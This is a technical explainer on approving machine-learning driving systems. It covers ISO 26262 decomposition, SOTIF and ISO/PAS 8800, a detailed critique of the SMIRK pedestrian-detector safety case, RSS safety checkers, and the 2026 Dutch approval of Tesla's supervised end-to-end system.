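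ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between redundant channels through ASIL decomposition. They can divide an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or into one at C and one at A. They can also keep one channel at ASIL D and develop the other under ordinary quality management. The channels must be sufficiently independent, so Part 9, according to ISO, includes an analysis of dependent failures. Using two networks at ASIL B may appeal to a maker that cannot develop one to ASIL D.

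The standard does not multiply error rates when it permits this, but the split makes sense only if the channels are unlikely to fail together. If each network misses one truck in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same truck once in a million. Networks trained on similar data are unlikely to behave this way, because some trucks are harder to recognise than others. Let *θ* be the chance that a network misses a particular truck, and suppose it is the same for both networks. Even if chance alone decides whether each network misses that truck, averaging over all trucks gives

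*P*(both miss) = mean(*θ*²) = (mean *θ*)² + variance(*θ*)

The first term is the rate at which both networks would miss a truck if their misses were independent. The second is zero only if all trucks are equally hard to detect. Suppose that 1% of trucks appear in low sun, that each network misses 10% of those, and that neither misses any others. Each network then misses one truck in 1,000, and both miss the same truck one time in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

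An auditor can check for this without a specification. In a test set of 100,000 trucks, each network would miss about 100. If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 100 × 100 / 100,000, or 0.1. In the low-sun example, the expected number is about 10, which would refute independence. Confirming independence is much harder. If the auditor found no shared misses, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000 (at 95% confidence), or 30 times the claimed one in a million.

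Salay and Czarnecki recommend diversity in both the type of model and the training data, but they do not measure how far either reduces shared errors. In their example of combining several models, all the models are trained on the same data and then vote. If that data contains no trucks with protruding loads, the models may all make the same mistake about such a truck, and the vote would confirm it. Comparing two networks while the car is driving has the same weakness, because it raises an alarm only when they disagree.

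A better second channel uses a different physical principle and as little learning as possible. In the design that Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope, a conventional program detects obstacles and its safety decisions override the network's, while the network improves the driving within the limits the program sets. The maker can then assign the full ASIL to the program. Lidar suits this role because it can detect an object without recognising it. Heavy spray may still blind a camera and a lidar together, and the program needs its own rules for ignoring overpasses. But engineers can write those rules down, review them and trace them to a hazard, which they cannot do for a second network.

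### The third edition

The second edition remains in force, and ISO confirmed its software part in 2024 (ISO, 2018). ISO is preparing a third edition. On 14 October 2026, it opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools (ISO, 2026). The hardware part went to ballot on the same day.

*What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (UL Solutions, 2024), published as the work was beginning, predicted that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and extend an annex on its configuration. This work was still unfinished in mid-2026. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a July overview by the consultancy Omnex, mentions about 300 comments on the software part and lists the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps the committees must fill. Omnex expects publication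 in the second quarter of 2028, while Ward had expected it at the end of 2027.

Ward also asks how the committees will keep ISO 26262 aligned with newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The stated scope of the draft Part 8 does not mention machine learning. It still limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has failed.

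## A pedestrian detector under SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, the other standard that Regulation 157 expects auditors to know, covers errors that a neural network makes when nothing has malfunctioned. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a limit of technical performance, such as a camera with too short a range.

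### Known and unknown hazards

An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance caused the mistake. Every car of the same type has the same insufficiency, but most will rarely encounter the condition.

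The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For a pedestrian detector, the areas might contain these examples:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person in dark clothes against low sun, whom the network often missed in tests | A person crossing in daylight, whom it reliably detected |
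| **Unknown** | A person carrying a large mirror, which nobody has tested and the network would miss | A person on stilts, which nobody has tested and the network would detect |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a known scenario is too dangerous, engineers can improve the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control to the driver. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for unlisted scenarios, for example through long road tests. Each hazardous scenario they find adds to the known hazardous area until they have dealt with it.

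Engineers need two values to decide when to stop. An acceptance criterion describes a reasonable level of risk, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is the result they will use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour in a given number of hours. ISO's examples use the letters X and Y in place of numbers, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own.

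Regulation 157 still refers to the preliminary version of the SOTIF standard, from 2019. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that this version covered driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, with a note that higher levels might need additional measures. The 2022 edition covers every level of automation and adds a clause on monitoring cars in use. An auditor who knows only the 2019 version has therefore learned a method written mainly for cars whose drivers watch the road.

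### What ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS add

ISO 21448 applies to learned components but contains little on how to build them. A late draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), had about six pages on machine learning, in an annex that was only guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, supplements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for systems that contain AI.

Engineers first set safety requirements for the AI component. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they derive these from the component's function, the safety requirements that the wider system assigns to it, a definition of its possible inputs, desired safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies that appear in operation. For a pedestrian detector, the inputs might include people 10 to 80 metres away in daylight. If detectors in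 cars on the road missed people under umbrellas, the engineers would add a requirement for the detector and another for its training data.

Engineers specify, collect, check and maintain a dataset through its own life cycle, much as they would any other safety-relevant part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift of attention from implementation to data and tools. Annex 4 of Regulation 157 does not give auditors a list of questions to ask about training data. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UN's expert group on AI in vehicles received a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in June 2026 and asked for another year to finish its own reference document.

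*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a much easier component, AI software that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The engineers first decided which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covered and which needed ISO/PAS 8800. They left out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A laboratory can measure charge, so the right answer is known for every test. The case shows that engineers can combine ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, but it offers little guidance on recognising people.

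*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a more detailed method, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it in the larger system. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the part of the safety case that uses it. The method mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, which describes most pedestrian detectors.

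### SMIRK's task and requirements

Outsiders can rarely study a complete safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one, along with the system's code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its detector is YOLOv5s, a small network with about 7.5 million parameters. The work predates ISO/PAS 8800, and the team used a draft of ISO 21448. The safety argument follows AMLAS, and its weaknesses could also arise with a newer network.

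SMIRK is a level 1 system, so the driver remains responsible. A radar tracks objects ahead, and when the time to collision falls below four seconds, the detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly filter, checks whether the object resembles the training images. The filter compresses the part of the image around the object and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar, so SMIRK does not brake.

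The team kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as possible. SMIRK operates on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake, or it could brake without reason, which the driver could not prevent. The team therefore set limits for both kinds of error:

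- **Detection:** within 80 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
- **Misses:** within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7%.
- **False detections:** within 80 metres, there may be no more than one per 1,000 images.
- **Sequences:** in 99% of sequences of five successive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.
- **Position and speed:** it must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

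The detector must also meet its requirements for pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

### SMIRK's data and test results

The data requirements fall under four headings. The images must be *relevant*, showing the road as the car's camera would see it. They must be *complete*, with pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from all angles. They must be *balanced* by gender and age and include images without pedestrians. They must also be *accurate*, so the box that marks each pedestrian has to contain the whole body and be at most 10% larger than necessary. An auditor can check these requirements without a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

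The simulator had eight human figures. The team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, distances and directions, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It trained the network on three figures and tested it on two others during development. The final test used the remaining three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran this test on 208,884 images.

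| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The filter corrected this, but it also rejected real people, and misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972.

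Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. However, they compare the last result with a limit of 3%, whereas their earlier requirement allows only 1%. With the filter on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An auditor who checked only the summary of results would have no reason to notice the discrepancy.

The false detections also need careful interpretation. The test counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true one overlap on at least half of the area they cover together. Some detections counted as false were of distant children whose predicted boxes fit badly, and braking for them would have been right. The team found this so confusing that it recommends internal training on how to read such results.

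The complete system then drove through 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes.

### The argument that joins the evidence

The safety case begins with the claim that the detector satisfies its assigned safety requirements within the ODD. Each AMLAS stage supports part of this claim.

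| Stage | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Define the component's role | System description, ODD and hazard analysis |
| Set its safety requirements | The limits on errors, which engineers from the partner organisations inspected |
| Manage the data | Data requirements, and checks that the images meet them |
| Train the model | Record of design choices, and tests on two new figures |
| Verify the model | Independent test on three more figures |
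| Install it in the system | Simulated drives, the anomaly filter and a log of known errors |

A reader can trace a claim to the test that supports it and can also find the assumptions. The most important assumption is that the team defined the detector's safety requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave this assumption open because it belongs to the safety case for the whole vehicle, and they warn against using AMLAS without the standards that cover the rest of the system.

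Another part of the argument would fail in a car approved under Regulation 157. When the filter rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. A level 3 system would need a different safe response to an unfamiliar object.

### From crashes per hour to misses per image

The SMIRK team took its limit of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of risk, and then checked that it worked in the simulator. ISO/PAS 8800 does not solve this problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises it for assuming that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the component, which they have not done for level 3 systems.

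Suppose the maker of a level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h accepts one collision with an undetected pedestrian in 100 million hours, and a person stands in the car's path once in 10,000 hours. Both rates are invented for this example. The accepted risk would then translate into a limit of one detector failure in 10,000 encounters.

At that speed, Regulation 157's minimum detection range leaves the car about half a second before it must brake, during which a camera taking ten images a second delivers five. Assume that the car stops in time if the network detects the person in any of the five. If *p* is the chance of a miss in the first image and *r* is the chance that a miss follows another miss, then

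*P*(the network misses the person in all five images) = *p* × *r*⁴

If the misses are independent, *r* equals *p* and the result is *p*⁵. But successive images are almost identical, so a network that misses a person in one will probably miss them in the next. The table compares independent misses with an *r* of 90%.

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses (*r* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* that meets the target | 16% | 0.015% |
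| Failed encounters if *p* is 7% | About 1 in 600,000 | About 1 in 22 |

The same detector can be far better than the target or hundreds of times worse, depending on a number that its average error rate does not include. A faster camera helps less than expected because images taken closer together are even more alike.

SMIRK's published counts show that misses within a sequence can be strongly correlated. Without the filter, the detector missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. In operation, the filter adds to the correlation because it keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once. SMIRK's requirement for sequences is therefore more useful than its limits for single images, and an auditor should ask for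 results by sequence.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend never assuming that failures are independent and measuring their correlation where possible. This measurement is especially important because single-image error rates are high. Adler and Klaes put the usual misclassification rate between one in ten and one in 1,000, while the strictest level in the general industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Combining several images can close that gap only to the extent that their errors are independent.

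*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general way to connect the two levels. Engineers begin with a scenario in which a wrong action would cause a crash, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car. They work out which sequences of perception errors would lead the car to take that action. The argument sets limits on how often the scenario occurs, how often such a sequence occurs in it and how often a crash follows. It leaves out harmless errors, such as failing to detect a distant vehicle that the car need not react to. The method requires much more analysis than an accuracy figure does, and it works only if the engineers have found all the dangerous sequences.

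### A failing group inside a passing average

SMIRK's miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2%, which met its limit, but the misses were very unevenly distributed. Adding the filter raised the number of misses for the woman from 74 to 87. For the construction worker, the number rose from 54 to 2,600, almost all within 50 metres.

All three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 of the close images. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of them, above the limit of 7%. Construction workers are also among the people most likely to be standing on a road. The filter probably caused these misses because it had learned from three figures in ordinary clothes and treated work clothes as unfamiliar.

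Borg and colleagues looked for weak groups by dividing the results by gender, age, distance and speed. The worker's errors appear in their table under "male pedestrians", because the worker was the only man in the final test. They mainly discuss children, whom the detector missed mostly beyond 80 metres, outside the required range. They also report that SMIRK did worse with pedestrians at the edge of the image, missing 22% of them with the filter. They attribute this to the known difficulty of recognising partly hidden people.

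The tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, which the team ran twice with slightly different values, and SMIRK braked in all eight runs. If each run had a 9% chance of failure, all eight would still succeed almost half the time.

An auditor could extend Regulation 157's scenario criterion to perception by requiring every error limit to hold for each group and condition separately. This works only for labelled groups. If the team had recorded clothing instead of gender, the failure would have been obvious.

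AMLAS allows for such discoveries because its stages form a loop, so engineers can return to the data after a poor test result. The team could add construction workers to the training images for both networks. It would then need different workers for the next test, because the original test would no longer provide independent evidence.

### Whether the test images represent the road

The final test used more than 200,000 images, but they showed only three people. Adding more images of the same people makes the result more precise for them but adds little evidence about anyone else. The scenery hardly varied either, apart from moving clouds.

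Even with varied images, the average depends on how often each kind appears. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, include this in their definition of a network's error:

*G* = Σ *O*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. *O*(*x*) is the probability that the input occurs in use, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if not. For SMIRK, the average of 3.2% applies to a road on which a third of pedestrians are construction workers. If construction workers were one in 100, the published counts would give a miss rate of about 0.7%. At roadworks, where they might be nine in ten, the rate would be about 8%. A manufacturer that reports an average should therefore say how it estimated *O*(*x*) and whether the estimate came from the roads in its ODD.

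Images without pedestrians are harder still to choose. SMIRK ignored cones, cubes and pyramids, but an auditor can infer little from this about how it would respond to dogs, scarecrows or a life-size picture of a person on the back of a van. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limited these examples, and consider how to specify them for artificial data an open question.

In answer to the broader objection, SMIRK's developers say they chose an extremely simple domain so that they could complete a safety case at all, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, while the work on data and installation would change most. They also published everything, so an outsider can check the argument and find the case of the construction worker.

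### Estimating the unknown hazardous area

Engineers can estimate how often unknown scenarios will appear, even though they cannot count them. Suppose they log every missed pedestrian during 1,000 hours of validation driving, sort the 200 misses by cause, and find that 20 have a cause that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the share of future misses with a cause not yet on the list at 20/200, or 10%. If the detector kept missing pedestrians at the same rate, a new cause would appear about every 50 hours of driving, which would be a good reason to continue validation.

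The estimate has serious limits. It includes only misses that someone notices, for example by comparing the camera's results with lidar, and an object that both overlook never enters the log. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes, and it does not measure how dangerous the new ones will be. A falling number of new causes is still better evidence than the team's statement that it can think of no more.

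Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the total error rate, whatever its causes. They start with limited confidence from the development process, such as a 90% belief that the network fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and update it with results from operation. Where the initial belief leaves something open, they assume the worst case consistent with it. This avoids the false optimism that can arise when a system has had few or no failures.

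The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Zhao and colleagues expect dependence between successive demands to matter little when failures are rare, but they call for further study. SMIRK's sequences suggest that the effect is large if each image counts as a demand. Counting a whole encounter with a pedestrian as one demand would be safer, although it leaves far fewer demands to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also describe changes in the mix of inputs as a major challenge for any argument from experience on the road.

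A safety case can also record such doubts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in which engineers add "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false. For SMIRK, one defeater might have been that the filter rejects people in unusual clothes. To answer it, the team would have had to count misses for each kind of clothing, and would probably have found the construction worker before declaring the requirements met.

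## Approving a car driven by one end-to-end network

The SMIRK team could set a limit on missed pedestrians because its detector is a separate part that reports each pedestrian it finds. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a driving path and may produce no such reports to apply a limit to. In April 2026 the Dutch authority RDW approved a car driven this way by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving.

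Regulation 157 does not cover supervised systems. Tesla's system requires the driver to watch the road and remain responsible throughout, so it counts as level 2 and comes under Regulation 171 on driver assistance. The case is still useful because an authority had to decide before sale whether an end-to-end network was safe enough.

### The legal basis

RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). RDW emphasises that the car is not self-driving and that the approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Tesla submitted documents covering more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and Article 39 exemptions, as Electrek (2026) reports. Article 39 of the EU's own type-approval law lets a member state approve technology for which no harmonised rules exist yet, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. The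 applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require.

Some of the exemptions concern the car's behavior, such as letting it adapt its speed to surrounding traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain. According to Traficom, others exist because the current rules do not fully fit an end-to-end system that works as a single entity.

Part of the difficulty comes from how Regulation 171 words its requirements. In the text published by the Official Journal of the European Union, "the system shall" introduces a requirement that the car must always meet, and "shall aim to" introduces one that it may sometimes miss. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to verify from performance, so the assessor examines the design instead, for example by analysing the control strategies. An assessor can measure how a car driven by an end-to-end network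 behaves, but its design is harder to examine because the network contains no written control strategy.

The approval also lacks the narrow operating domain that made Drive Pilot easier to assess. RDW's head of type approvals said drivers could use the system in all road conditions, including narrow streets and paths used by cyclists (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

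### What RDW tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. The 3,000 hours are nearly 200 times the sixteen hours of road testing that can suffice under Regulation 157. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis.

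The analysis compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. This measures the car and its driver together, so if the network steers towards a cyclist and the driver corrects it, no crash appears in the data. The comparison is sensible for a level 2 system, but it would not support an application for level 3, where nobody has to watch the road. The result also depends on who drove the test cars. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers ran the trials, and professional testers probably watch the road more closely than customers do.

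RDW attributes much of the safety to the driver. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". Both times it credited the strict monitoring of the driver. Traficom likewise describes the driver's supervision and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk.

Outsiders cannot check the comparison. RDW cites commercially sensitive information, and Tesla asked for the safety file to stay confidential, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). RDW has rejected claims that Tesla's data were misleading, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argues in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports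 the safety claim, and points to two American investigations, one of them into Teslas running red lights. RDW says the American and European software versions are not comparable.

As a precaution, RDW requires Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year.

### How other countries responded

The approval relies on an exemption, so other EU countries may accept it before an EU vote but do not have to. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted it by June. According to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), an Estonian official justified the decision on the grounds that the driver is ultimately responsible, although speeding remained a concern.

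Finland took longer and recognised the approval on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports. Traficom had examined what happens when the system makes a sudden mistake. The driver must first move a hand to the steering wheel, which may be turning, and at 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres every second. Traficom also warned that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations Tesla has not trained it for.

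The main public dispute was about speed. Drivers could let the system exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so a Tesla might do 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. According to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), RDW approved a reduction to 10% in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds, in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), that the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that Germany had made its support conditional on the 10% limit and a new name. RDW decided that the changes did not require amending the approval.

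Tesla made concessions on the speed margin, the name and driver monitoring. An authority can specify all of these in words or numbers and check them in an afternoon. It is much harder for a foreign authority to demand a particular change in how the network responds to cyclists.

EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the population, and a rejection would void the national approvals. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, long one of the sceptics, will vote in favour. A favourable vote would also oblige the European Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Traficom expects that the technology would then be open to all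 manufacturers after about two years, so a decision on one company's network would affect the rules for the others.

### How an end-to-end network differs

When a car's driving software is built from separate parts, each part passes on a result that an engineer can read and compare with the truth, such as a truck 60 metres ahead travelling at 70 km/h. The layers of an end-to-end network instead pass each other long lists of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.

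Developers often train such a network to imitate human drivers, using the path a driver took as the correct answer. Because training adjusts the whole network at once, the early layers learn to extract whatever helps predict that path. This can include cues that a list of objects would omit, such as a pedestrian's glance or the spray behind a truck.

The term "end-to-end network" covers several designs. UniAD, a research network from 2023, is trained as a whole but still has distinct modules for tracking, prediction and planning, whose results engineers can read. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, published in 2025, has about 10 billion parameters. It takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what it is about to do, and produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Traficom describes Tesla's system as camera-based and says it can operate without identifying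 lane markings.

### The network against Annex 4

If a manufacturer sought approval for a car driven by one end-to-end network at level 3 on motorways, Annex 4 of UN Regulation 157 would apply. Four of the annex's requirements are written for a system made of parts.

| Annex 4 requires | With separate parts | With one network |
|---|---|---|
| How each sensed variable affects behaviour | A rule linking, say, the gap ahead to braking | Measured responses to chosen changes in the scene |
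| The function of each unit | Perception, prediction and planning, each with its own outputs | "Drives the car" |
| How the maker determined the system logic | Requirements and design decisions | Training data, training objective and release tests |
| Response to a simulated fault in one unit | Possible at every link between parts | Possible only before and after the network |

**Sensed variables.** If perception and planning are separate, the maker can explain how the planner uses the distances and speeds that perception extracts from the camera image. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate step, so its maker has to explain directly how the image affects the steering. Instead of explaining this, the maker's engineers could take a simulated scene, move a truck from 60 to 50 metres away or switch on its brake lights, and record how the car's path changes. The results would usefully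 show an auditor how the network responds in the scenes tested, but they would not be the general description that the annex calls for.

The annex defines a unit as the smallest division of the system that it considers, and treats each unit as a single entity. A maker could therefore declare the whole network one unit and satisfy the wording with a block diagram containing a single block. The same diagram must also outline perception and decision-making, which the network does not separate. Many developers add outputs that display the detected cars and lanes, and an auditor can check these against the actual scene. But the network may steer by other internal signals, so displaying a truck correctly does not prove that the network took it into account when planning the path.

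The requirement on system logic is the easiest to apply to an end-to-end network. A trained network's logic comes from its training examples, the measure of success used in training and the tests used to choose which version to release, and a manufacturer can document all three. For instance, if the developers rewarded smooth driving too strongly, the network may learn to brake late, and an auditor who knows the training objective can look for that. The documents explain why the network is likely to behave in a certain way, but not why it took a particular path.

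In a fault test of a driving system built from separate parts, the authority can delete a truck from the list of detected objects and check whether another part still stops the car. An end-to-end network has no such list. The authority can still disconnect a camera, shut down a computer, or replace the network's output with a dangerous path. Replacing the output tests whether any component between the network and the wheels rejects the dangerous path; without such a component, the car follows it.

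Tests of the whole car, such as the track tests and the cut-in benchmark, work just as well on an end-to-end car, so its approval would have to rely on them more heavily.

### A checker that can overrule the network

The usual approach is to apply Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope to planning. A conventional program between the network and the wheels checks each path the network proposes and replaces any that breaks the program's rules. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its driving software for the Mercedes CLA runs a conventional safety system alongside an end-to-end network.

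Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules for such a checker. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the supplier Mobileye proposed it in 2017. It covers safe distances ahead and to the side, right of way, and caution where the view is blocked. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v_r* *ρ* + ½ *a* *ρ*² + (*v_r* + *a* *ρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v_f*² / (2*B*)

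where *v_r* is the speed of the following car, *v_f* the speed of the car in front and *ρ* the response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. During the response time, the following car might still be accelerating at *a*, and afterwards it brakes only at *b*, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and the following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The following car covers 11.4 metres before it starts braking and 67.4 metres while braking. The car in front needs 30.9 metres to stop. The safe gap is 11.4 + 67.4 − 30.9, or about 48 metres, which is slightly more than two seconds at that speed.

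When the gap falls below this value, the checker overrides the network and brakes. Engineers can prove mathematically that if the car started with a safe gap, it will stop without hitting the one in front, however badly the network plans. The proof does not cover a car that cuts in too closely, because the gap is then unsafe from the start, or other vehicles driving into the automated car.

The proof also depends on the chosen values. If the maker assumes that its own car always brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe gap shrinks to about 25 metres. That assumption fails on a wet road. An auditor can at least see the number and challenge it, and can test the checker by feeding it a path that leads into a truck. This makes the fault test in Annex 4 meaningful again.

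The formula's terms describe the real cars, but the checker has only perception's estimates of them. If perception misses the three metres of pipe behind the truck in the earlier example, the checker accepts a true gap of 45 metres as 48. If the truck then brakes as hard as the formula allows, the car will stop three metres too late. An error in speed can cause a larger shortfall. If the car in front is travelling at 70 km/h and perception reports 80, the true safe gap is about 55 metres, seven more than the checker requires. If perception misses the car in front altogether, the checker treats the lane as empty and approves any path through it.

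This dependence is a problem for an end-to-end design, which was meant to do without the list of objects that the checker needs. The maker has to build a second perception system to supply that list, preferably one based on lidar or radar, because two camera networks can make the same errors. If the car relies on cameras alone, an auditor should ask the maker how it prevents these shared errors.

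The checker also covers less than the driving network does. It can prevent the car from following too closely, but it has no rule for a police officer's hand signals or a confusing diversion at roadworks, so those decisions are left to the network.

### Driving tests and stated reasons

Researchers often evaluate a planner by comparing its path with a human driver's recorded path. In this open-loop test, the network's mistakes don't affect its later inputs, because every image comes from the human's drive. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car follows the network's path, and the next image shows where that path led. A network that drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb must then recover from a position that may be rare in its training data.

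Open-loop scores can be almost meaningless. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that, on a widely used dataset, a simple planner given only the car's own speed and recent motion scored about as well as much larger networks that used camera images. Most recorded driving consists of carrying on as before, so the planner could do well without seeing the road.

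*Bench2Drive* (2024) is a closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes, each containing a situation such as a cut-in or a pedestrian stepping out. UniAD, which had done well in open-loop tests, completed about 16% of the routes without an infraction. SimLingo, a 2025 network, completed about 67%. That is a rapid improvement, but a failure rate of one in three is far higher than an authority could accept. These research networks have far less training data than a carmaker has, so their results do not predict how a Tesla would perform. UniAD's result is still a good reason for an authority to reject open-loop results as evidence of safe driving.

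A network's written explanations may not be an adequate substitute for the missing system logic. An auditor could compare "slowing because the truck ahead is braking" with the scene, but the planned path may not depend on that text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether it does. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and route reduced them sharply. The paper suggests that the reasoning is largely a by-product of training.

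Nvidia reported that further training of Alpamayo-R1 improved the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%. Consistency does not show that the actions depend on the reasoning, because a network can learn to produce a fitting explanation for a path it would have chosen anyway. An auditor should therefore ask for an experiment in which engineers alter the explanation, for example by replacing "braking" with "accelerating", and check whether the path changes accordingly.

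### The developers' case

Developers of end-to-end systems argue that separate parts only appear safer because people can read them. Information is lost each time one part passes its output to the next, and a planner that receives "pedestrian, 12 metres" has no information about whether that person has noticed the car. Hand-written rules also fail in city traffic, where nobody can list every way to pass a double-parked van. A single network can get better at handling rare situations whenever the maker adds examples, and Tesla says it has trained its system on billions of kilometres of real driving.

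Traficom, the Finnish authority, found that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. Its overall view was positive, although it withheld recognition. If an end-to-end car does crash less, refusing to approve it because its documentation is harder to read would lead to more deaths.

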